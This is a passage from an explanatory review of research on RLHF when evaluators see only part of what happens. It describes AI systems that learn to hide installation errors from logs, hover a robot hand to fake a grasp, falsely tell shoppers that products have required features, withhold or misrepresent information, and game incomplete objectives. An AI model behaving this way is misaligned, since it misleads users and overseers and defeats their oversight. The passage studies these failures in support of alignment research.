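| After installing the drivers, the AI | True performance | Apparent, $p_H = 0.5$ | Apparent, $p_H = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
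| tries CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

The less suspicious evaluator trains the AI to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The more suspicious one trains it to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible error leaves no doubt about what happened. This second behavior is called overjustification. Stopping never looks best, whatever the value of $p_H$, because it always leaves the silent log, while an attempt with errors hidden leaves that log only if it fails and otherwise shows a success.

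### Logs that nobody wants to read

In Example B, the AI has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installation leaves a message only if it fails. The AI can ask for verbose output, which proves success, but the evaluator would rather not read it. A quiet success is worth 5, a verbose one $5 - r$, and a failure −1. If the log contains nothing about NumPy, the evaluator assigns probability $p_D$ to a quiet success and $1 - p_D$ to the AI having skipped the installation.

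Skipping NumPy is worth nothing but has an apparent value of $5p_D$. Verbose installation is worth $p(5-r) - (1-p)$ and looks exactly that good. Skipping therefore looks better than verbose installation when

$$p_D > \frac{p(6-r)-1}{5},$$

which is 0.3 when $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1$. The table leaves out the value of Python, which is the same in every row:

| After installing Python, the AI | True performance | Apparent, $p_D = 0.9$ | Apparent, $p_D = 0.1$ |
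|---|---|---|---|
| skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| installs it quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| installs it with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Quiet installation is actually the best action, but training never selects it, whatever the value of $p_D$, because a quiet success looks the same to the evaluator as doing nothing, and an attempt also risks a visible failure. Training instead rewards the AI for doing nothing if the evaluator is trusting, or for producing clutter if the evaluator is sceptical.

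More scepticism can thus replace inflation with overjustification. In both tables this improves true performance, from −3.4 to −2.5 when the AI attempts CUDA openly and from 0 to 1.5 when it installs NumPy with verbose output. Neither result matches the best policy, because a suspicious evaluator still cannot tell whether a log shows no errors because none occurred or because the AI hid them.

Filan suggests that overjustification may even be worthwhile, since developers who worry about what an AI is doing and have to design the next one benefit from being well informed. That seems right for a verbose log. It is less persuasive for the doomed CUDA installation, which has a cost of 3.5 and shows the user only that the AI did not secretly attempt it.

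Lang and colleagues also ran Example A and Example B as computer experiments with a simulated evaluator whose choices followed the formula exactly. In every run of Example A, the learned behaviour switched where the theory predicted. Example B had four exceptions, all close to the predicted switch between verbose output and skipping. The results confirm the algebra, but they do not measure $p_H$ or $p_D$ for a real person reading a real log.

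### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns policies that are exactly optimal according to a model fitted to unlimited data. A real AI may never learn to discard error messages, and training may improve both apparent and true performance for a long time before the two diverge. The theorem also doesn't quantify the damage. Depending on the task, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ may be slightly worse than $\pi^*$ or ruinous.

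The evaluator in the model also only reports which sequence seems better and doesn't try to steer the AI. Lang and colleagues show that steering would not always help. Suppose an AI has three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, each named for its usual outcome. Outcomes *b* and *c* look the same, and action *c* occasionally leads to outcome *a* by accident. The evaluator wants *c*, but no pattern of choices by the evaluator leads the AI to it. If the evaluator favours the shared appearance of *b* and *c*, the AI learns *b*, which produces that appearance every time, and if the evaluator favours the appearance of *a*, the AI learns *a*.

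The problem disappears if the evaluator is an ideal reasoner who knows the AI's policy. In the CUDA example, half of the installations fail and the AI hides those failures. An evaluator who knows this reads every silent log as a hidden failure, setting $p_H$ to 1. The policy's apparent performance then falls from 4.5 to 3, its true performance. Lang and colleagues prove that, for such an evaluator, apparent and true performance are equal for every policy ($J_{\text{obs}} = J$), so training improves true performance. The evaluator would not even need the logs, because knowing the policy and the environment is enough to work out the average return.

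They call this case unrealistic, and evaluators who already knew the policy in such detail would have little left to judge. But it does draw attention to the evaluators' beliefs, which the theorem holds fixed. Developers train in rounds, and evaluators who discover hidden failures in one round will be more suspicious in the next. To discover those failures, they need evidence from outside the log. Developers who know what their evaluators believe can also build those beliefs into training, though this may leave some ambiguity about what the evaluators value.

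Another simplification is that observations depend only on the state of the world, not on what the AI tells people about it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots whose words shape the evaluator's beliefs. In one task, a simulated shopper cannot see the features of three products and has to ask the chatbot about them. The shopper's utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacks a required feature, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. When a small language model learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one exchange, the trained chatbot said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed, when none of the three did.

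Liang and colleagues' remedy is to delay the shopper's rating of the chatbot until the shopper has made a choice and a separate simulation has shown how the purchase turns out. True utility then rose during training and became positive. The chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, as long as the simulated outcome does not depend on what it claimed. The method works for a missing 8K screen because the shopper would notice that it was missing. It offers less protection against a flaw that the shopper never notices or that the simulation leaves out.

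Li and colleagues add a second AI, a monitor that reads the complete record of the agent's work and earns rewards for exposing deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's accusations and penalises the agent for those it confirms. Li and colleagues prove that the agent does not benefit from deception in equilibrium if the verifier is perfect, at least one truly best policy is honest, and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluators' error. In role-playing tasks with small language models, the method reduced deception by 26% more than the strongest alternative. The method addresses cases where the evaluator was not shown the evidence, but giving the monitor and verifier the full record will not supply a concept they both lack.

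### Is "deceptive" the right word?

The definition of deceptive inflation does not refer to what the AI knows, believes or intends. Lang and colleagues build on a philosophical account of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The rise in $\bar E^+$ represents the false beliefs, and the rise in $J_{\text{obs}}$ represents the other goal. Emmons told Filan that he and his coauthors deliberately left out the agent's mental processes so that the definition would cover an AI that had found misleading behaviour by trial and error. The definition therefore covers the robot hand, even though the hand is not aware of being watched.

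This makes the label depend on the evaluator. Suppose a robot opens a refrigerator door and a confused owner concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. The owner's error increases and the robot looks better, yet it is odd to call the robot deceptive. Emmons answers that the definition best fits ordinary usage when training selected the behaviour. Training would not favour opening the door if doing so had no effect on ratings. But if it reliably earned a thumbs-up, the robot would learn to do it *because* it misleads, and calling the robot deceptive seems less strained.

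The choice of reference policy also matters. An AI that stands still leaves you knowing less than one that reads you the phone book, but few people would call standing still deception. Comparing the AI with the truly best policy avoids most such cases, since that policy has no reason to read out phone books. However, as Filan points out, the best policy might inform people of a great deal as a side effect of doing its job well. An AI that informed them less could then count as deceptive merely for being less capable.

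A stricter test is whether the behaviour depends on what the other person believes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment that could help to show this. An AI has made a trade using a non-public source and has to report on it to a manager called Amy. The researchers vary whether Amy already has a complete record of the trade's origin, a partial record or no record, and whether she will read the report. If the AI conceals the source only when Amy doesn't know it and will read the report, that suggests it is managing her beliefs. If it writes the same misleading report in all six conditions, a learned habit is a simpler explanation.

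"Deceptive" accurately describes the effect on the evaluator but suggests a plan that may not exist, and "inflation" alone would have been enough. Whether there is a plan matters in practice. A robot hand that learned to mislead evaluators by hovering in front of one camera will keep hovering in the same place if someone moves the camera, and the trick will fail, but an AI that models its evaluators' beliefs can find a new trick. Still, showing that an AI has no intention to deceive does not show that its evaluators are judging it correctly.

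### Values that the objective leaves out

In Example A, hiding the error directly changes what the evaluator sees. An AI can also do harm by neglecting something that the evaluator's scores never reflect. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI an objective that includes only some of them. An evaluator's blind spots can produce such an objective. If the evaluator's estimate of some quality is the same whatever the AI does, improving that quality does not raise the apparent return.

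Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, the system maximises it with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. In the simulation, optimisation helps at first, but then the gains shrink and reverse. People end up worse off than at the start, whichever two attributes the objective contains.

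Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because as long as any is left the AI can trade a little of it for more of a mentioned one. They also prove that, under further conditions, the AI eventually pushes people's well-being below any given level, however low. This requires that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, and that pushing the world ever further in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are typically enough to meet the second condition.

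The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every attribute competes with every other for the same resources. This is plausible for attention on a web page, but less so for the robot hand, which uses roughly as much electricity to hover as to grasp. If preserving a hidden quality takes no extra resources, the AI may preserve it by chance.

They consider two remedies. The AI could leave every attribute the objective doesn't mention unchanged, but it would have to know what those attributes are. Or the person could keep updating the objective to include whatever matters most at the time. They prove that this guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. But in their model, the person sees the whole state of the world before each update. Someone who couldn't perceive community well-being would never know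 when to add it to the objective. Updating therefore helps with values that are hard to write down in advance, but not with differences the person cannot perceive.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a gentler version, in which the AI cares partly about its score and partly about the true objective. The AI then puts too little effort into unevaluated qualities, though it may still put some effort into them. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the AI gives equal weight to its score and to the true objective. If evaluators score only one of the two qualities, the paper's formula implies that the AI splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of evenly. The total value falls by only about 5%, so a large distortion of effort can cause only a small loss.

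They also argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems use more tools. Each tool can be used well or badly, and so can each pair of tools, so the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 20 tools give at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of them that evaluators cover shrinks towards zero. That follows from their assumptions, but this share counts everything to be checked equally. If most of the 210 hardly matter, evaluators could cover a small fraction of them and still catch most of what is important.

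### When a helpful assistant hides things

In the cases so far, AIs hid information because they were trained on the wrong objective. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an AI that shares a person's goals would ever hide information from them, in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI want the same thing, but only the person knows at the start what it is. An AI action *interferes* with observation if it gives the person strictly less information than another available action with otherwise identical effects.

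Often such an assistant has no reason to interfere. In one example, logging is off and a CUDA installation has a 50% chance of success. The user can then run an experiment that gains 1 if the installation succeeded and loses 2 if it failed. The user's best choice without a log is to skip the experiment, but a log lets the user run it only after a success, for an average gain of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging back on and reveals its own failures, which is the opposite of what RLHF rewards in Example A.

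But Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which the best assistant does interfere. In one, a user lists the available versions of CUDA. The assistant knows which versions work with the user's other software, but the user doesn't. If the assistant can't tell the user, it can delete the incompatible versions from the list, and the user will pick one that works.

An assistant can also have a reason to misrepresent options to a user if doing so helps it learn what the user wants. For example, a user is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose for the user between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics. If the assistant makes one of the current options look like a graphics machine, the user's choice reveals which kind they prefer. Most people would call this a lie, even if it leads to better choices later.

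The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command, one worthless and the other worth either 1 or 7. A long manual page explains which is better and by how much. A short summary explains only which is better, so a user who reads it expects the better setting to be worth 4. In the model, people make fewer mistakes when more seems to be at stake. With $\beta = 1$, the user gains about 3.93 on average from the summary and 3.86 from the full manual, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

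Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send unlimited messages without penalty, at least one of the best solutions involves no interference. The user of the CUDA list, for example, needs only a note about which versions are compatible. In the preference case, the user must also be able to send messages to the assistant. Neither result covers people who make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues add that real messages take time to read, and that people and AI systems will sometimes fail to understand each other.

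Being right about an AI's goals matters most when the AI draws distinctions its overseers cannot. If they lack the concept that separates good options from bad, they may not understand a note explaining the difference, but they can still choose well from a list with the bad options removed. This works only if the AI has the goals they think it has. An AI with other goals could shorten the list to suit itself, and the overseers might not be able to tell from the list alone which AI they had.

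Emmons and colleagues call the assistant's deletions interference rather than deception because someone who knows its policy can still form accurate beliefs. If the assistant is known to delete only incompatible versions, that person can tell from a shortened list which versions are compatible. Judged across the whole policy rather than one action at a time, the deletion adds information. They prove that there is always a best solution that avoids interference in this wider sense, although it may require the person to follow an elaborate code that nobody would adopt in practice.

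In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) studies a similar partnership in which only the person knows what they want and only the AI knows how good its proposed action is. The person can trust the AI or oversee it, and the AI can act or ask first. Tong attributes the resulting gap to oversight communication that is not credible.

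## Can evaluators' values be recovered by modelling what they cannot see?

If an evaluator approves of a hovering robot hand because they mistakenly think it has grasped the ball, their approval is still evidence that they value grasping. A trainer (the developers and the software that turn feedback into a training signal) who knows about the mistake can credit the approval to grasping instead of hovering. Lang and colleagues worked out how much this correction can recover, and Lang and Forré later generalised the result.

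Standard RLHF fits a return function to the evaluators' choices, assuming they saw everything. The repaired version adds a *belief model*, which specifies what an evaluator believes happened, given each observation. For each candidate return function, the trainer works out what an evaluator with those values and beliefs would choose, and keeps the candidates that match the recorded choices. If only one is left, the trainer has recovered the evaluator's values despite the evaluator's mistakes.

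### What the feedback leaves open

Suppose the trainer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and writes them in a table $\mathbf B$, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible sequence of states. Each row contains the probabilities the evaluator assigns to the sequences after that observation, so it adds up to 1. Multiplying the table by the return function $G$ gives $\mathbf B \cdot G$, the apparent return of every observation. The evaluator's choices reveal nothing about $G$ except the differences between these apparent returns.

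In their Theorem 5.2, Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ predicts exactly the same choices as the true one if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

As before, the constant $c$ is harmless. The *kernel* $\ker \mathbf B$ contains every change to the return function that, for every observation, averages to zero under the evaluator's own probabilities. $\Gamma$ adds up the rewards of states into returns, and its *image* $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The *ambiguity* is the set of changes that belong to both. More comparisons of the same kind cannot reduce it, since the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

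The proof starts from the fact that if two return functions predict the same choices, their apparent returns differ by a constant. Each row of $\mathbf B$ sums to 1, so subtracting that constant from one of the return functions makes their apparent returns equal. $\mathbf B$ therefore maps the remaining difference between the return functions to zero. That difference also comes from rewards for states, because both return functions do.

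The robot hand shows how much damage this can do. Take the evaluator who sees the hand over the ball and thinks there is a 90% chance of a grasp. Two very different return functions lead this person to make identical choices:

| Outcome | What the video shows | True return | Alternative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand holds the ball | Hand over ball | 1 | 0 |
| The hand hovers in front of the ball | Hand over ball | 0 | 9 |
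| The hand is beside the ball | Hand and ball apart | 0 | 0 |

The apparent return of "hand over ball" is 0.9 under both the true return function and the alternative, since the alternative gives $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$. But an AI trained on the true function should grasp the ball, while one trained on the alternative should hover. The trainer with a belief model knows that 0.9 is a weighted average of two values, but not what they are.

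The trainer can rule out the alternative, which most people would dismiss as absurd, by assuming that a hover is worth the same as any other miss. A grasp must then be worth 1. But this assumes part of what the trainer was supposed to learn about the evaluator's values. Showing the evaluator one hover from the side would be better. The score for that clip would give the value of hovering, and the trainer could then work out the value of grasping from the scores for the flat videos.

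### Two software installations

Example A, in which the assistant can suppress error messages while installing CUDA, has an ambiguity of this kind. A successful installation always produces the same log, whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, adding $x$ to the value of a success with suppressed errors and subtracting $x$ from the value of an open success changes none of the evaluator's choices. When half of installations succeed and $r = 1$, trying openly is truly worth 3.5 and trying with errors hidden is worth 3. Any $x$ above 0.5 reverses the order, so a trainer who knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly could still teach the AI to hide errors.

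Example B has no ambiguity, although its silent log could also mean either that the assistant installed NumPy quietly or that it skipped NumPy. The trainer can work out the value of skipping from other logs. The evaluator scores one log in which NumPy fails with Python installed and another in which it fails without Python, and the difference between the scores is the value of having Python. Adding this to the score for doing nothing gives the value of installing Python and skipping NumPy. The value of a quiet success is then the only unknown in the silent log's score. If the evaluator gives a 90% chance to a quiet success and scores the silent log 4.5 points above a known skip, a quiet success must be worth 5 points more than skipping.

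This subtraction works because the return is a sum of rewards for separate states, so Python is worth the same whatever happens next. If the return could be any function of the whole sequence, the value of Python might depend on what followed it, and we could learn nothing about the silent log from the visible failures.

Lang and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated evaluator in four cases, all with $r = 1$. They gave the software the evaluator's exact beliefs and choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of state sequences, then computed the best policy for the return function it learned.

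| Case | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief model | Truly best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, $p = 0.5$, $p_H = 0.5$ | Tries CUDA, hides errors | Tries CUDA, hides errors | Tries CUDA openly |
| A, $p = 0.1$, $p_H = 0.9$ | Tries CUDA openly | Stops | Stops |
| B, $p = 0.5$, $p_D = 0.9$ | Skips NumPy | Installs NumPy quietly | Installs NumPy quietly |
| B, $p = 0.5$, $p_D = 0.1$ | Installs NumPy with verbose output | Installs NumPy quietly | Installs NumPy quietly |

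The belief model led to the truly best action in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF in none. But Lang and colleagues attribute the success in Example A to luck, because the ambiguity remained and the software happened to select a compatible return function with the right best action. The theory can explain the other two successes, both in Example B.

The lucky case does show how the AI behaves when the repair succeeds. It stops after installing the drivers, even though the suspicious evaluator underrates this by 5.4 points, and no longer attempts a doomed installation just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

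Modelling what evaluators cannot see can also make behaviour worse when several return functions fit the feedback. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of these functions lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does. They suggest looking for learning methods that choose safely among the functions or act cautiously while several remain possible.

### When the belief model is slightly wrong

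No trainer will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers small errors, provided there is no ambiguity. Suppose the trainer uses a table of beliefs that differs from the true one by at most $\rho$, and picks the return function that fits the feedback best. For small enough $\rho$, the error in the result satisfies

$$\lVert \tilde G - G \rVert \le \rho \cdot \lVert G \rVert \cdot Q\Big(\big\lVert (r(\mathbf B)^T r(\mathbf B))^{-1}\big\rVert,\ \lVert r(\mathbf B)\rVert\Big),$$

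where $r(\mathbf B)$ is the table $\mathbf B$ applied only to return functions in $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, and $Q$ is a polynomial of degree 5. Halving the error in the beliefs halves the bound. But the bound also depends on the inverse in the formula, which is large when very different return functions lead to almost the same feedback.

In Example B, the sceptical evaluator gives a 10% chance to a quiet success, which is worth 5 points, and therefore scores the silent log 0.5 above a known skip. If the trainer wrongly assumes 20%, it infers that a quiet success is worth only $0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5$. With a 50% chance of success, quiet installation then seems to be worth 0.75, which is less than the 1.5 for verbose installation, so training selects verbose installation again. Any assumption above 12.5% has this effect. With the trusting evaluator, whose true figure is 90%, the silent log scores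 4.5. The trainer then infers a value of at least 4.5 for a quiet success whatever figure it assumes, so training always selects quiet installation. Errors about the sceptical evaluator matter more because that evaluator's feedback hardly reflects the value of a quiet success.

Random noise is less of a problem than missing information. Lang and colleagues show that noisy observations still determine the return function if the evaluator reasons correctly and rules nothing out in advance, and if the noise doesn't erase any difference between sequences. This holds even if the trainer doesn't know which observation the evaluator received. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) takes a related approach, treating a person's beliefs and interpretations as part of a hidden state that the learner has to infer, and bounds the resulting error.

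### Beliefs about features

Nobody who reads a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to every sequence of states that could have produced it. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in features, such as "ball grasped" or "code contains a vulnerability". As in their formula for the return, $\lambda$ gives the extent to which each feature $\omega$ is really present and $R$ gives how much the person likes it. They add a function $\epsilon$ for the extent to which the evaluator *believes* each feature to be present after observation $o$. The evaluator's score is then

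$$G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \sum_\omega [\epsilon(o)](\omega)\cdot R(\omega).$$

The same $R$ appears in the return and in the score, so the evaluator's mistakes are all in $\epsilon$. The trainer knows the features, $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and has to find $R$. The trainer may also know in advance that only some values of $R$ are possible. A belief model is *complete* if every possible $R$ that fits the scores gives the same return function, leaving no ambiguity.

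One of their examples is an evaluator who scores blocks of code on four features. The feature strengths in the table come from that example. Suppose, for illustration, that this evaluator values a vulnerability at −10, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
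| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block 4 contains a vulnerability that the evaluator didn't notice. A trainer who assumes the evaluator saw everything can work out from blocks 1 to 3 that validity is worth 3. Block 4 also scores 3, so this trainer concludes that vulnerabilities are worth 0. A trainer who knows what the evaluator believed learns nothing about vulnerabilities, because the evaluator believed that none of the four blocks had one. The scores would be the same whether a vulnerability was worth −10 or +10. Recognizing this uncertainty is an improvement if the trainer responds with caution, but Lang and Forré point out that a fit to these scores could end up rewarding vulnerabilities.

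Suppose a fifth block has the same true features as block 4, but the evaluator spots the vulnerability and gives it a score of −7. The trainer with the belief model infers that a vulnerability is worth −10, and can correct the score of block 4 from 3 to −7. The trainer without one has two identical blocks with scores of 3 and −7, so it fits their average of −2 and estimates that a vulnerability is worth −5. If evaluators caught only one such vulnerability in ten, this trainer would estimate −1, while the trainer with the belief model would still infer −10 from the one they caught.

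Lang and Forré prove that a belief model is complete if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator has believed to be present:

$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_{o} Z_{\xi o}\, \epsilon(o).$$

The true return is then the same weighted sum of the evaluator's scores. In practice, evaluators have to notice each kind of problem sometimes, but they don't have to notice it every time. Prior knowledge can also make up for missing feedback. In another of their examples, the trainer is learning which stories a child, Alice, enjoys, and none of the stories she has rated is scary. If the trainer knows that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, her ratings of stories with moral lessons are enough to infer how much she likes scariness.

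An evaluator who misses every vulnerability, or has no concept of one, never meets the condition. The belief model can then describe the blind spot, but the evaluator's values cannot be recovered from the scores.

### A stand-in for the evaluator

Writing down a real person's features and beliefs is still far too hard, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement that would suffice. One belief model *covers* another if, for every $R$ possible in the second, the first has one that gives the same returns and scores. They prove that the trainer can use any complete model that covers the evaluator's true one to recover the true return function, without knowing the evaluator's features.

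One example has a robot hand and a button on a grid of four squares. They can be arranged in sixteen ways, but the evaluator distinguishes only three: same square, neighbouring squares and diagonal squares. A model with all sixteen arrangements covers the evaluator's model, because it can give equal values to arrangements that are rotations or mirror images of each other. The evaluator watches from below, so an arrangement and its upside-down mirror image look the same. If the trainer allows these two to have different values, the feedback is compatible with rewarding a button press in one and penalising it in the other. The ambiguity disappears if the trainer requires equal values and also knows that only pressing matters.

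A larger model is more likely to cover the evaluator's own model, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity about the evaluator's values. The trainer needs a model rich enough to express those values and restricted enough for the feedback to determine them.

Lang and Forré propose to build one from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI such as the ones behind chatbots. They would use the pattern of activity inside it as the list of features. In the case of the robot hand, this would work as follows:

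1. The foundation model processes the flat video in the way that the evaluator would. Its internal activity indicates that the hand has grasped the ball.
2. The trainer fits a weight to each internal unit so that the weighted sum matches the evaluator's score. Since the score is high, the pattern for "grasped" gets a high weight.
3. The foundation model processes the complete record, including depth. Its activity now indicates a hover.
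4. The trainer applies the same weights to this activity. The pattern for "grasped" is absent, so the hover gets a low score.

This works only if there is a linear translation from the AI's internal activity to the evaluator's features, both for what really happened and for what the evaluator believes happened. Nobody has to find the translation, because the trainer uses only the weights. As evidence that the translation may exist, Lang and Forré cite research on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity down into patterns people can interpret. The AI also has to be capable enough, because an AI that cannot tell a correct proof from a flawed one has no pattern that could translate into "correct".

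Step 1 is the most fragile. If the AI recognises the hover in the flat video when the evaluator does not, the method will link the evaluator's high score to the pattern for "hovering", and step 4 will reward hovers. Lang and Forré's "most precarious assumption" is that a foundation model can be made to represent what the evaluator believes, and they suggest three ways to do it.

When the evaluator's only limitation is missing information, the trainer can show the AI exactly what the evaluator saw. The reward model learns from the evaluator's view and then scores the complete record, which is only a small change to standard RLHF. This approach seems the most promising of the three, but it depends on the AI drawing the same conclusions as the evaluator from the same partial view, so a suspicious evaluator and a trusting one would need different models.

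When the evaluator has the evidence but can't judge it, the trainer could begin the AI's input with "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator:". But this may change what the AI writes without changing what it represents internally. Lang and Forré mention studies in which researchers could read the truth of a statement from a model's internal activity even when its output was false.

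The last option is to use an earlier version of the AI, from before it became better than the evaluator. But that version and a human expert may well have different blind spots, even if they make the same number of mistakes.

Completeness is also hard to achieve for a model of this size. If the AI's activity varies along 4,000 independent dimensions, the condition above requires at least 4,000 suitably varied observations. Lang and Forré's guarantee also assumes that evaluators give numerical scores. Comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant, which may not carry over from what the evaluator saw to what happened. Lang and Forré present the scheme as preliminary and suggest testing it first on simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers already know.

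### Beliefs about what the AI will do next

Evaluators' beliefs about how capable the AI is can also affect their choices, even when they see a clip in full. Suppose a clip ends as a self-driving car leaves the motorway to take a short cut along a narrow mountain road. An evaluator who thinks the car drives well may approve, while one who thinks it drives badly would rather it had stayed on the motorway. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar et al., 2025) proposes a model of preferences that includes such beliefs.

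They also ask which evaluator beliefs would be best for training, and prove an upper bound on the trained AI's error that depends on how far the evaluators' actual beliefs are from the best ones. In their simulations, it was often a mistake for evaluators to assume that the AI would act perfectly from then on. For example, an imperfect driver who learns from evaluators who assume this will take the mountain road and may die there.

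In a study with human participants, people's beliefs about an AI's capabilities affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. A model of evaluators' beliefs fitted in one round of training may therefore be out of date in the next, once evaluators have seen the AI improve or fail.

### Who knows what the evaluator missed?

An obvious objection to this approach is that the trainer has to know where the evaluator's beliefs differ from the facts, and the evaluator cannot tell the trainer because evaluators cannot see their own blind spots.

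The objection is weaker when the trainer has another source for the facts. An evaluator who mistakes a hover for a grasp can't report the mistake, but can say whether they think the ball is in the hand. The trainer can then check that belief against the simulator's coordinates. A developer who chose the camera or designed the log also knows what it leaves out.

The question is harder to answer when nobody knows the facts. Correcting the score of block 4 requires knowing that it contains a vulnerability. Lang and Forré rely on the foundation model for this, so the corrected score is only as good as the AI's representation of the code, which the overseers cannot check. The trainer also needs to know which questions to ask evaluators, and can't ask them about a feature they have no concept of.

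Could the trainer instead work out the evaluator's beliefs from the choices themselves? Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that nobody can learn both a person's values and the way the person chooses from behaviour alone, without further assumptions. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows how this problem arises for evaluators with limited attention. In Xing's model, the log-odds that an evaluator prefers one answer to another are

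$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the evaluator would find after thinking it through, $\beta$ is the attention that this particular comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a liking for whichever answer comes first. Suppose there is no default. A small difference of 0.2 with full attention ($\beta = 1$) and a large difference of 2 with slight attention ($\beta = 0.1$) both lead the evaluator to pick the better answer 55% of the time. Xing calls such comparisons hard because close and hard because hidden. Standard RLHF treats both as close. More votes would measure the 55% more precisely, but would not reveal which kind it is.

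Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators compare B with C fairly carefully ($\beta = 0.5$), A with B less so (0.1), and A with C hardly at all (0.05). The log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.1 for A over C, so most evaluators prefer the better answer in every pair. But a standard fit, which has to give each answer a single score, puts B at about 0.13, A at 0.07 and C at −0.20. B ranks first because evaluators detect its lead over C more reliably than A's larger lead over C.

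The choices can still show when a model that gives each answer one score is wrong. Under such a model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to the log-odds of A over C. Here they add up to 0.6, but the log-odds of A over C are 0.1. Xing looked for such mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models, and found more than sampling noise could explain, so no single set of scores fits the votes. This doesn't show that attention is the reason, since people who judge different pairs by different standards would produce the same mismatches.

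Other measurements can help to separate the two kinds of hard comparison. Xing analysed a second dataset, in which researchers recorded people's response times and gaze as they made perceptual comparisons, and found that response times carried information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. Response times may help when an evaluator hesitates, but are less likely to help when an evaluator is quickly and confidently wrong, like the people who thought they saw a robot hand holding a ball.

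A more direct method is to have people judge a sample of cases twice, once with the usual view and once with a second camera, more time or an expert's help. The trainer can then estimate what evaluators usually miss from how their verdicts change. The second look costs more, and Lang and colleagues cite work by Mallen and Belrose on how to divide a budget between cheap judgements and careful ones. The estimate includes only the mistakes the better-equipped evaluators can catch, and the trainer has to assume that evaluators make similar mistakes in cases nobody judged twice.

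## What have experiments found about evaluators' blind spots?

To correct for evaluators' mistakes, we need to know how often people make them and whether training an AI on people's judgements makes the mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by asking people to judge a language model's work before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers already knew the right answers.

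In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote code for a competition-style problem, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and Wen and colleagues had already dropped 20 recruits whose practice work was inaccurate, careless or dishonest.

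The reading model learned from one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This approximated the evaluators' judgments fairly well. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, compared with a correlation of 0.63 among the evaluators themselves.

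| Before and after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
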